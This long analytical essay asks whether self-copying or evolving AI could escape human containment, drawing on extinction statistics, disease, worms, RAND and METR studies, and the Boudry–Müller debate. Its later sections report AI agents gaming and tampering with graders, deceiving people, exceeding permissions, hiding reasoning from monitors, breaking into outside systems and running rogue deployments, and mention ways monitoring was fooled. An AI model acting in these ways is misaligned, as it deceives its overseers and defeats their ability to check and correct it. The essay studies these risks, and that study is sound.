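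### Two hundred thousand years of survival

No blind process has ever wiped out humanity, and Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) worked out how much this fact can tell us. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, they assumed that natural processes, including disease, asteroids and volcanoes, have a constant yearly probability *μ* of causing human extinction. The probability of surviving for *t* years is then

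*P = e^(−μt)*

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" uses that record to limit the annual chance of extinction from natural causes. If that chance were 1 in 14,000, the probability of our species lasting this long would be less than one in a million, so the paper rules out anything higher. If it were 1 in 87,000, the probability would be one in ten, so the paper concludes that the true figure is probably lower. The same one-in-ten threshold, applied to the roughly two million years the genus *Homo* has survived, gives 1 in 870,000, or about 0.01% per century.

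One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation, so we might see a long record even if the risk were high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues replied that if the risk were high, most observers should find themselves early in their species' history, with a short record. Survivorship would badly distort the estimate only if a species had to last something like 200,000 years before it could produce scientists. They also found that their bounds were consistent with how long other mammal species and extinct human relatives lasted.

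The bound doesn't apply to catastrophes that leave survivors. It is also an average over past conditions, when people mostly lived in small, scattered groups. Modern travel spreads diseases much faster, although medicine also helps people fight them better.

### The frogs that could not plan

Amphibians had survived for much longer when a new fungus reached them. Chytrid fungus infects their skin, which many use to breathe and to absorb water and salts, and the infection can stop their hearts. The fungus probably originated in East Asia and spread around the world during the twentieth century, helped by trade in live animals. *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (Scheele et al., 2019) estimated that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, of which 90 were extinct or presumed extinct in the wild. Other researchers have argued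 that the evidence linking the fungus to many of these declines is thin, so the numbers are uncertain, but few dispute that it has driven species extinct.

A disease that infects only one species often dies out before it kills the last host, because the survivors are too scattered to infect one another. Chytrid fungus can infect hundreds of species, and some carry it without becoming very ill, so it can keep infecting a rare frog species long after that species has become too small to sustain the fungus. A pathogen that lived in many other species would be more dangerous to people for the same reason. Warnings about mirror bacteria describe such a pathogen.

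Frogs could evolve resistance, and a few populations seem to have done so, but only people could quarantine, disinfect or identify the fungus that was killing the frogs. On the Spanish island of Mallorca, researchers cleared the fungus from infected ponds by removing the tadpoles of a threatened toad, treating them with an antifungal drug and disinfecting the ponds. But people took years to find the cause. Researchers had suspected pollution, ultraviolet light and other causes, and they did not identify the fungus until 1998, after the declines had peaked in the 1980s.

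After Europeans reached the Americas in 1492, smallpox, measles and other diseases spread through populations with no previous exposure to them. Koch and colleagues (2019) estimated that about 90% of the inhabitants, or some 56 million people, had died by 1600, though war, enslavement and famine contributed. Indigenous societies lost control of most of two continents to invaders who had strategic awareness, and the diseases made that conquest much easier.

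A long record of survival is therefore evidence of safety only from the kinds of threat that were present while it accumulated. Many of the lost amphibian species had probably existed for more than a million years, so the method used for humans would have given them a tiny yearly risk of extinction just before the fungus arrived. Newer kinds of replicator have much shorter records. The Morris worm disrupted the early internet in 1988, 38 years ago. From those years alone, the same method shows only that the yearly risk of extinction from computer worms is probably below about 1 in 17. The real risk is surely far lower, but the evidence for that has to come from how worms work, because the record is too short. We have no record at all for mirror bacteria.

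### Sorting the cases

The table counts harm as large-scale if it does more than $1 trillion in damage. Putting a price on deaths is contentious, but even at $100,000 per death, nine years of deaths from antibiotic resistance at the 2021 rate would pass that threshold.

| Process | Did it persist? | Did it do large-scale harm? | Did it disempower its opponents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | For thousands of years, until 1977 | Yes | Not by itself |
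| Rinderpest | For centuries, until 2001 | Probably | No |
| New World screwworm | Yes, by surviving in South America | No | No |
| Antibiotic-resistant bacteria | Yes | Yes | No |
| Diamondback moth | Yes | No, at current costs | No |
| Ofria's fast copiers | Through the first test and one revision of it | No | No |
| Chytrid fungus | Yes | Yes, to amphibians | Yes, for dozens of amphibian species |

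Chytrid fungus is the only entry with a plain "yes" in the last column, and its victims could not plan a defence. This fits the containment claim, but people could also have been lucky in which opponents they met. Most of the opponents that people have beaten or held off were familiar ones whose behaviour they had centuries to learn. Smallpox had been killing people for thousands of years when Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, and stopping it took another 181 years.

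## How quickly can governments, militaries and companies respond?

People facing a new threat can't draw on centuries of experience as they did with smallpox, so more depends on how fast they react. Reaction time is the time it takes to notice that something is wrong (detection), work out the cause (attribution), choose a response (decision) and carry it out (action).

### From genome to vaccine

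Health officials in the Chinese city of Wuhan reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019, several weeks after the first known patients fell ill. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 11 January 2020. Within two days, the American company Moderna and US government scientists had settled on a vaccine design, and a volunteer received the first dose on 16 March. On 2 December, 326 days after the genome was published, Britain authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech, the first approved after a full-scale trial. Nearly all of that time went into testing and manufacturing, and countries had reported about 1.5 million deaths by then.

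In 2021, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, proposed cutting this time to 100 days, and the G7 governments endorsed the target. Barnsley and colleagues (2024) estimated that vaccines on that schedule would have prevented a further 8.3 million COVID-19 deaths.

Progress has been fastest where a candidate vaccine already existed. Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, in January 2025 and began a trial of a candidate vaccine four days later. Nobody has yet had to meet the target against an unfamiliar virus. In August 2025, the US government cancelled 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind the fastest COVID-19 vaccines.

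Even 100 days could be too long. If infections doubled every three days and nothing slowed them, a virus would spread from one person to half the world's population in 99 days under the logistic model. Before vaccines arrived, countries slowed COVID-19 with measures that didn't require a detailed understanding of the virus, such as isolating the sick, closing borders and keeping people apart. Several Pacific island states used these measures to keep it out until 2022.

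### Working out what is attacking

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested how officials might handle an attack whose source they don't know. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which 50 people in total, including current and former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second round, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out and were spreading worldwide.

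If China had attacked, the players wanted to mobilise forces to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan, but if an AI had, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They doubted that a government could do both, so acting on the wrong guess could make the right response impossible. They also thought the government would be poor at shutting down infected machines, partly because private companies own most of them and some come from abroad.

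The exercises do not show how long attribution would take, since RAND wrote the one-week delay into the script. Real cases have taken longer. The United States formally blamed North Korea for the WannaCry worm in December 2017, seven months after the attack. But Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, had stopped most of the spread on the first day without needing to know who had written the worm. He registered an internet address he had found in its code, and the worm turned out to shut itself down if that address existed.

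The same should be true of a blind process. People need to know how it spreads, but there is no culprit to deter or negotiate with. The players in RAND's exercises wanted a psychological analysis of the AI's intentions, which would waste time if the AI had none. They also identified measures worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be infected and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

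### Defences that don't wait for a decision

Stock exchanges respond to sharp price falls automatically, without waiting for a human decision. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes. They halt it again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes, an automatic five-second pause in a major futures market gave buyers time to return, and prices there began to rise.

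The losses at Knight Capital, an American broker, show what can happen without such a pause. On 1 August 2012, its faulty software sent out millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $440 million in 45 minutes. Staff noticed quickly but didn't understand the cause, which was that one of eight servers had missed an update. Although nothing in the software was working against them, engineers trying to fix the problem made all eight servers malfunction by removing the update from the other seven.

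Automatic defences can also backfire. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the markets on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended it because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before it stopped trading.

A trading halt works because the exchange controls the whole system, the warning sign is a single number, and a mistaken halt does little harm. Filters could have contained fast computer worms, but only if they had started within minutes or hours. Filtering meets the three conditions less well, because thousands of organisations run the internet and blocking the wrong traffic can shut down something important.

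### What extinction would take

A RAND team also asked whether an AI could kill every human. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that it could not, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They examined three threats:

- **Nuclear war.** Firing all of the more than 12,000 existing warheads would probably leave survivors.
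- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of engineered pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but something would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
- **Warming.** Carbon dioxide would not be enough. A few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases, which is less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, could leave nowhere habitable.

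The team concluded that an AI would need four things and would fail if it lacked any one of them. Vermeer thought none of the scenarios could happen by accident. But the team studied an AI using weapons or industry, where causing harm takes a long series of steps. A process that does harm by copying itself needs fewer steps.

| What RAND says an AI would need | Could a pathogen manage without strategic awareness? | Could self-copying software? |
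|---|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | It doesn't need one; the fungus that wiped out frog species had none | Perhaps not, if enough damage followed from copying alone |
| Control of the physical systems that do the killing | It doesn't need any, since infection does the killing | Only if it spread into weapons, factories or utilities and then operated them harmfully |
| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide for long enough | It can spread before symptoms appear, and people carry it unknowingly | Selection can favour copies that inspectors miss |
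| The ability to continue without people | Yes, if it also lives in other species or in soil | Not today, since people run the power stations and replace the hardware |

A pathogen comes closest, but it can't search for the last survivors. It reaches an isolated community only if something happens to carry it there, such as an animal, the wind or a supply ship. For software, the fourth condition is the most difficult, because a worm that brought down the power grid would stop most of its own copies.

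Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI in control of the world wouldn't need to hurry, because it could have billions of years to kill everyone and could order some people to kill others. This is a good reply about an AI that understands power. It also shows why extinction is too strict a test, since people would lose control of the future before they died out. But it does little to explain how a process without strategic awareness could win. A pathogen can't give orders, so it has to do its damage directly.

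### Shutting down a rogue AI

Suppose that detection and attribution have succeeded, and everyone agrees that a dangerous AI has spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) looks at what the United States could then do alone and at short notice.

| Option | What it would take | Why it might fail or cost too much |
|---|---|---|
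| Nuclear explosions high above the ground, whose electromagnetic pulses damage electronics | About 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land at high strength | Buildings shield computers, power grids could collapse, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack |
| Withdrawing the routes that tell internet traffic where to go | Control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of them probably outside the United States | A capable AI might set up other routes |
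| Shutting down the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | Control of 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States | Stored copies would keep working for about a day, and software can use the numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnecting major exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Satellites and private links would remain |
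| Releasing programs that copy themselves and use up the AI's computing power | Software that can break into the same machines and adapt as it spreads | The AI might defeat it, or people might be unable to remove it afterwards |
| Releasing another AI to find and delete the first | An AI as capable as the one it hunts | Limits that kept it under human control might also make it lose |

Vermeer thinks the two kinds of software are relatively more likely to work, though still speculative. An AI working for people could also run on whole data centres, while its opponent had to steal processing power. The internet measures would only contain a rogue AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that prevention and advance planning matter more. However, he left out local measures, such as cutting the power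 to a data centre, which he says would probably be better wherever people knew which targets to hit.

Several of the weaknesses in the table depend on an opponent that understands what people are doing. Software without that understanding would not plan new routes after losing the old ones or store backups in shielded buildings before a nuclear pulse, but it might not need to. Slammer chose numerical addresses at random, so shutting down the system of website names would not have affected it. People would also have just as much reason to hesitate, because the responses would do them the same harm whether or not the opponent understood anything.

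People have tried fighting one replicator with another. In August 2003, an unknown programmer released Welchia, a worm that deleted the Blaster worm from infected computers and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia's traffic then clogged networks, including Air Canada's.

### AI systems that copy themselves

In 2024 METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an analysis of what might happen if AI agents escaped and then earned or stole money to run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive obstacle to the number of copies growing very large. It also argued that the authorities would struggle to shut down all the copies once they had spread across many hidden groups of processors.

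The population's growth rate would depend on how much each copy earned. If every copy earned 10% more than its running costs each week and spent the surplus on new copies, a hundred copies would take almost two years to become a million. If each earned twice its costs, the same growth would take about three months. Both figures leave out competition for work and processors, which would slow growth, and large thefts, which could speed it up.

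Evidence since then suggests that models can copy themselves more easily than they can keep those copies running. In *SOCK*, Raizada and Chavarria (2025) tested whether a range of models could make working copies of themselves that persisted in different computing environments. The models had significant difficulty, partly because they lost track of earlier information. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* describes later work in which Palisade Research found that models could copy themselves to other machines without human help.

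Nobody was trying to remove those copies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examines whether agents could keep running when a company tries to stop them, using access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep it going if the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and the companies have since released more capable models.

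METR also reports that the agents were good at work that is easy to check, such as finding software flaws, and much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish or appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no cases in which they took egregious actions to gain long-term power. Exceeding permissions to finish a task is close to power-seeking without strategic awareness, since an agent can take unauthorized resources just because the next step requires them.

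Power-seeking without strategic awareness is easier to catch than a plan to escape detection, but monitors are not perfect. A METR researcher who spent weeks working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled its monitoring software with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An AI that reasons in writing would have to plan in the equivalent of those notes.

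### Cyber defence in autumn 2026

Companies and governments are now defending themselves against attackers who use AI agents. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that it had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers combined tools built for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The tools worked quickly, searched exhaustively and learned from failed attempts. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the attacks were "noisy", so defenders could detect them easily. The NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

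Weeks earlier, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had said that the number of known weaknesses was growing quickly. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month.

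According to Martin, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting flaws. But a fix doesn't protect users until they install it, as the WannaCry outbreak showed.

The time available to respond is shrinking. On 1 December, after news that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Reducing exposure is probably more valuable, because a machine that attackers can't reach is safe even if its owner is slow to patch it.

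Defenders also have AI, but NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* cautions that they can't use it the way attackers do. This is probably partly because a failed attack does the attacker little harm, while a defensive program that shuts down the wrong server causes the kind of outage it was meant to prevent.

People choose the targets of these attacks, decide what to steal and replace tools that stop working, so the evidence is more useful for judging the speed of defence than for judging what a process without strategic awareness could do. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says that AI is unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors but highly likely to increase their speed and scale. Software that spread without a criminal directing it would have no one to redesign it once defenders learned to recognise its activity, unless it could redesign itself.

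### Armies and insurgents

Insurgents are human, but the political scientist Dominic Johnson has argued that selection helps explain why they do so well against stronger armies. In *Darwinian selection in asymmetric warfare* (2009), he points out that a powerful army kills or captures many insurgents, while insurgents kill a much smaller share of the army. Careless insurgents and their bad tactics therefore disappear quickly, and the survivors pass on what worked. The army's bad tactics last longer because they are rarely fatal. Insurgents also tend to vary more in background and method, which gives selection more differences to act on.

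The war in Iraq fits this account. When American troops jammed the radio signals that set off roadside bombs, insurgents switched to wires, pressure plates and infrared triggers. In February 2005, Marine commanders urgently requested 1,169 trucks built to withstand such bombs. Twenty-seven months later, in May 2007, the US defence secretary made buying these trucks the Pentagon's top priority. Everyone knew what was killing the soldiers, so detection and attribution did not cause the delay.

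The insurgents could also think, so it is hard to tell how much of their progress came from selection. Bomb makers watched the jammers at work and designed around them, which no germ can do. Winning such a war is also easier than disempowering humanity. Weak sides often win by lasting until the stronger side decides to go home, which humanity as a whole cannot do. Johnson's argument does explain how a process under heavy attack could improve faster than the people attacking it, since those people have little pressure to change while they are winning.

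### Warning signs and correction

People can learn from failures that don't kill them, however, and from other people's failures. Carlsmith relies on this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He expects problems to appear first in weaker AI systems and controlled settings, where people can study them, and expects people to work harder to fix a problem as the damage grows. This is a large part of why he gave only a 40% chance that power-seeking AI systems would go on to disempower humanity if they had already caused a trillion dollars of damage. He thus thought it more likely than not that people would correct the problem in time, even with systems that understood power.

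He also doubts that warnings are enough. People may treat a symptom but not its cause, so the fix fails in a more capable system. Some may keep deploying risky systems because they get the benefits while everyone shares the danger.

A process without strategic awareness should give more warnings than one that has it, because it can't choose to behave well while it is too weak to win. But if people respond only by deleting the systems they catch misbehaving, more and more of the remaining systems will be ones that misbehave where nobody looks. This happened with Ofria's organisms. He stopped getting warnings while the problem continued, and he found out only because he was also measuring how fast the whole population copied itself.

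## Would AI systems that evolve in the open escape human defences?

People select among AI systems when they delete those they catch misbehaving and when they choose which to copy, sell or build on. Since 2023, philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have debated whether this selection will produce AI that works against people. They also disagree about what would happen if AI systems began to copy themselves without permission.

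### Competition between developers

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition among companies and armies will shape AI more than its designers' intentions will. He thinks AI systems meet the three requirements for natural selection.

His main example concerns the limits that companies place on AI agents. A careful company tells its agent not to break the law, and a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent may rarely break the law, but it does better when breaking it is profitable. Its owner gains ground on rivals, who copy the design. Human overseers check everything at first, but stop after months without a mistake because checking costs money. This can happen even if nobody wants lawless AI, and careful developers can't prevent it by being careful themselves.

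Hendrycks calls the traits that win such contests "selfish". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand the influence of AI at people's expense. An AI system that helps engineers build a more capable but less understandable successor has acted selfishly in this sense, whatever it was trying to do. A process without strategic awareness could therefore have these traits. But later in Hendrycks's story, AI agents deliberately manipulate their overseers to avoid being switched off, which takes strategic awareness.

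Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, use an economic model to study a similar problem. Firms that want only profit use AI to automate production, including the production and promotion of AI itself. Machines that skew production in favour of machines can then displace machines that produce efficiently, even though no firm intends this.

Hendrycks also expects the process to be fast, because AI systems could edit their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour and go through many generations in minutes. That may be true of software that modifies itself unsupervised, but a company that trains and tests each new model before releasing it sets a much slower pace.

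### The domestication argument

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets the minimal requirements for selection but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same requirements, and it made dogs docile because breeders killed aggressive animals or kept them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's conclusion depends on a narrower kind of selection, in which nobody is choosing.

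The test comes from biology, where researchers usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats pass only partly, since most choose their own mates. AI systems pass easily. OpenAI designed GPT-5 and decided to release it. The model did not emerge from slightly different copies of GPT-4 competing in the wild. Developers also borrow ideas from competitors and redesign systems from scratch, which makes the process even less like natural evolution.

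Boudry and Friederich claim only that people who domesticate AI get the traits they select for, which need not be safe. If an army bred AI systems to be as lethal as possible, those systems would be domesticated too, like dogs bred to fight. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks about AI that "goes feral", meaning that it copies itself without human supervision and competes for computing time and money. They think such AI could gravely endanger human societies if its copies also varied.

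### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the journal PNAS. The paper draws a distinction much like the one between domesticated and feral AI. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, AI systems spread in an open environment and whatever spreads best becomes common.

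Müller and colleagues draw some of their evidence about ecosystems from simulations. In Tierra, a simulated world that the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites soon evolved that were too short to copy themselves, so they used their neighbours' copying code. Müller and colleagues report that cheating, parasitism and deception appear reliably in such worlds, even among very simple programs.

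They conclude that AI could become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals without having a brain. *Robot Evolution*, an earlier paper on the ethics of evolving robots, makes a similar point about ants and wasps, which achieve a great deal through numbers and cooperation.

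AI could also evolve faster than living things, because it could use inherited learning and directed search instead of relying on lucky mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to bacteria acquiring resistance genes from other species, since an AI system might find the code it needs on the internet. The article is sceptical of Müller and colleagues' larger suggestion that AI may be bringing about a "major transition" in evolution, comparable to the appearance of DNA, noting that the trends they cite, such as growing scale and complexity, also occur in ordinary evolution.

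### Does domestication keep working?

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Breeders selected cattle for milk and maize for larger cobs, and neither trait affected people's ability to control either species. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people's advantage in that ability lets them control other species. Each round of successful breeding could therefore make the next round harder to supervise.

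Müller and colleagues also doubt that anyone controls the whole process, which they think looks more like ecology than farming. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy and alter them cheaply. A company may select for docility, but social media platforms may then select for engagement and criminals for skill at attack.

Boudry replied to both points in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a version of which appeared in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He argues that selection by many people with different tastes is still breeding. He notes that no central programme produced medieval crops or dog breeds, and argues that a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all lineages evolve in the same direction. In his view, criminals who breed AI for attacks would do harm, but the harm would come from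 human intentions.

The dog comparison supports him only in part. Breeders wanted different sizes and coats, so breeds vary enormously in both, but nearly all breeds tolerate people because nearly every breeder wanted that. Almost everyone who chooses an AI system rewards it for seeming capable and helpful, so a trait that made systems seem that way without making them so could spread even if people chose independently.

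Boudry uses chess programs to argue that greater cognitive ability need not make a system harder to control. They are now far stronger than any grandmaster, yet people can control them as easily as they could decades ago. He thinks a drive to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* supports this view, noting that organisms must constantly maintain themselves or die, whereas a language model takes its goals from its users.

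Chess programs show that ability and ambition are separate. But a chess program models only a board, so it learns nothing about its operators by getting better at chess. Developers now select AI agents for writing software, finding security flaws and persuading people, skills that could help a system get around its operators even if it had no wish to. This supports the worry about control, but it doesn't show that the systems will escape.

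### Selection for fooling the breeder

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a breeder scenario in which AI systems design their successors and people decide how much computing power each design gets. Designs never return to an earlier form, so the model represents them as an endlessly branching tree. A design's long-run success depends more on how well its descendants do than on how well it does now. Without further assumptions, the population's average success may fall towards zero, because an AI system may design successors worse than itself.

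Harris also assumes that there is a limit to how much computing power a design can win, and that every design has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of successors just like itself. Under these assumptions, the population concentrates on the most successful designs it can reach. If fooling human evaluators adds to a design's success on top of its real ability, evolution favours both ability and deception.

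For example, suppose people allocate computing power in proportion to a score. An honest design earns 8 points for ability, while a rival earns 7 for ability and 3 more by fooling the evaluators. If every copy is exact, the ratio of rivals to honest designs grows by 25% each generation. A rival that starts as one design in a thousand becomes the majority after 31 generations, even though people control all the copying and nobody wants deception.

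Boudry denies that current AI systems deceive in any sense that matters. He argues that language models produce deceptive text because they learned from human writing and tend to continue whatever story they are given. Companies also retrain models that deceive, so deception should reduce a model's chance of having successors. But retraining removes only the deception that companies detect. In Lo and Zhao's model, penalties favour real compliance only within a certain range of strength. Weak penalties leave misbehaviour advantageous, and very strong ones can make faking compliance or evading control more advantageous than complying.

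They cite evidence for this from real systems. When researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, the models learned to hide it if the pressure was strong. In an evaluation at OpenAI in 2026, about 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents were domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's test, since OpenAI decided which models to train and run. The case shows that people can control which systems are copied and still get behaviour they did not want, though it does not show that selection had favoured deception over generations.

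Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on a well-defined computational task instead of by human judgement. That would remove the reward for charming an evaluator, but it wouldn't help if an AI system could alter the measurement, as the self-modifying agent did when it removed the markers that a test relied on. Harris also finds that even when the most successful designs win, catastrophe remains possible if nothing limits how much a high-scoring design can harm people. In his model, AI systems don't communicate with each other or adapt their strategy to human behaviour, and both could make supervision harder.

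### The July exchange

Boudry condensed his case into a commentary for PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. It appeared in July with a response, *Reply to Boudry*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong because people can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and testing behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other machines to do so. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but say the ability makes the move to an ecosystem scenario possible.

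Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answered that breeders have always judged by appearance, and bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing about genes. This is true, but a breeder's mistake with a dog does limited damage. He also argued that a moth with deceptive markings has a stake in the deception because its genes spread if the trick works, whereas deceiving people successfully doesn't affect whether a deployed language model is copied in future. That may hold for a single deployed copy, but a line of models has the same stake as in Harris's example, because developers build on the versions that score well.

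Müller and colleagues also want governments to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry replies that excessive caution has caused deaths, for instance by slowing nuclear power and genetically modified crops, though he is open to special rules for irreversible catastrophes. Both sides support the most important measure, a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves. Their dispute about precaution matters more for another proposal by Müller and colleagues, that human control over AI reproduction should be centralised and complete. Models with published weights probably could not meet that standard.

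### What is agreed and how close the danger is

Hendrycks's critics agree with him and with Müller and colleagues that selection can work in software and that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous. Boudry, one of the critics, even thinks that AI will probably go feral at some point, by accident or because someone releases it on purpose. He expects that eradicating it would be very hard, since each attempt would favour the copies best at evading it. So both sides expect that feral AI could persist.

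They disagree about whether the danger is near, whether breeding can produce dangerous AI without any escape, and what would follow an escape. On timing, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is too vague for regulators to use. They propose checking any AI system, together with the software around it, for five properties:

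- It can create new copies or instances of itself.
- Changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- It has some way of producing variation, such as rewriting itself.
- Some pressure, such as test scores, popularity or survival, favours certain variants.
- It has access to an outside environment, such as web browsers, cloud computing or robots.

Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, as a step towards an ecosystem. It clearly has the three middle properties. But Boudry points out that its designers chose the coding tests that decide which agents have offspring, and that none of the agents reproduce in the wild. The prototype worm that worked out its own attacks had the first and last properties, on an isolated network. Together the two systems have shown all five properties, but neither has shown all of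 them. Rana and Singh would require developers to keep records of each system's ancestry and to bar systems from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves unsupervised.

### Does imperfect containment have to fail?

Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect control of reproduction will select most strongly for ways around it. They are right about the direction of selection, but a population under attack can die out before it produces a variant that escapes. Smallpox, for example, was eradicated even though vaccinators never reached everyone.

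Suppose that 10,000 copies of a feral program are running. Between one sweep and the next, each copy becomes two, and each sweep deletes 60% of them, so the population shrinks by 20% per round. A variant that is better at hiding loses only 40% and grows by 20% per round. The evolutionary-rescue formula then gives these rough chances that the program survives:

| Chance that a new copy is better at hiding | Chance that the program survives |
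|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 86% |
| 1 in 1,000 | nearly 100% |

The sweeps are equally imperfect in every row of the table, but the rows differ in how often copying produces something useful. Random errors in a program's code nearly always break it or do nothing, so a feral program that varied only by accident would probably belong near the top. One that used a language model to redesign itself after each loss could be near the bottom. The claim that only complete containment works is therefore too strong for simple programs but may be roughly right for capable ones. Survival would be more likely if some copies were already good at hiding before the first sweep.

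### Parasites and competitors

Boudry expects that if AI goes feral, it will enter an arms race with humans that neither side wins permanently. He argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that viruses often become milder. But parasites rarely do so because they need their hosts in order to spread, and Ray's parasites depended on their neighbours in the same way. AI may not depend on humans like this. Diseases also don't reliably become milder. The main form of smallpox was still killing about three in ten of its victims in the twentieth century.

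Feral AI would need people for a different reason, to supply it with power and hardware. In Lo and Zhao's model, this dependence stops AI from driving human numbers to zero, but selection can weaken it. AI lineages that invest in recovering from their own failures may come to need less human help. Even without technical progress, as a self-sustaining AI population grows, there is less human help for each lineage, so each gains less from being helpful. Beyond a certain capacity for self-repair, selection favours AI that is not helpful at all, even if people can identify the helpful systems perfectly.

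Even an AI population that needed human workers could leave people without power. Cattle are in no danger of extinction because people depend on them, but they do not control their own future. The parasite argument is therefore better evidence against extinction than against disempowerment.

If AI stopped needing people, competition would be a better comparison than parasitism. Two species that live on the same limited resource may not both survive, and one can die out without the other ever attacking it. Grey squirrels, introduced from North America, have replaced red squirrels across most of England and Wales without aiming to, by eating much of the same food and carrying a virus that kills red squirrels. Boudry mentions one exception to his rule, the large animals that prehistoric people helped to exterminate, and attributes it to the gap in intelligence. But those hunters could also eat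 other things, so a shortage of mammoths did not stop them the way a shortage of hosts stops a parasite.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that an efficient self-copying system will sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. Data centres use electricity, land and water that people also need. But people have the advantage while they own the power stations, because they could cut off an AI system that took too much electricity. Grey squirrels can find their own acorns, so the comparison with them fits only when AI can obtain and defend energy without human workers, or when people can no longer cut off its supply without harming themselves.

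### What computer viruses can show

Boudry's other precedent is the long contest between malicious software and its opponents. He points out that defenders have always caught up long before a virus infected every computer, even when the virus could alter its own code. But in *The Selfish Machine?* he and Friederich cite most computer viruses as an example of copying without variation. A virus that scrambles its code to look different usually still behaves the same way. When malicious software has improved substantially, it has generally been because people rewrote it.

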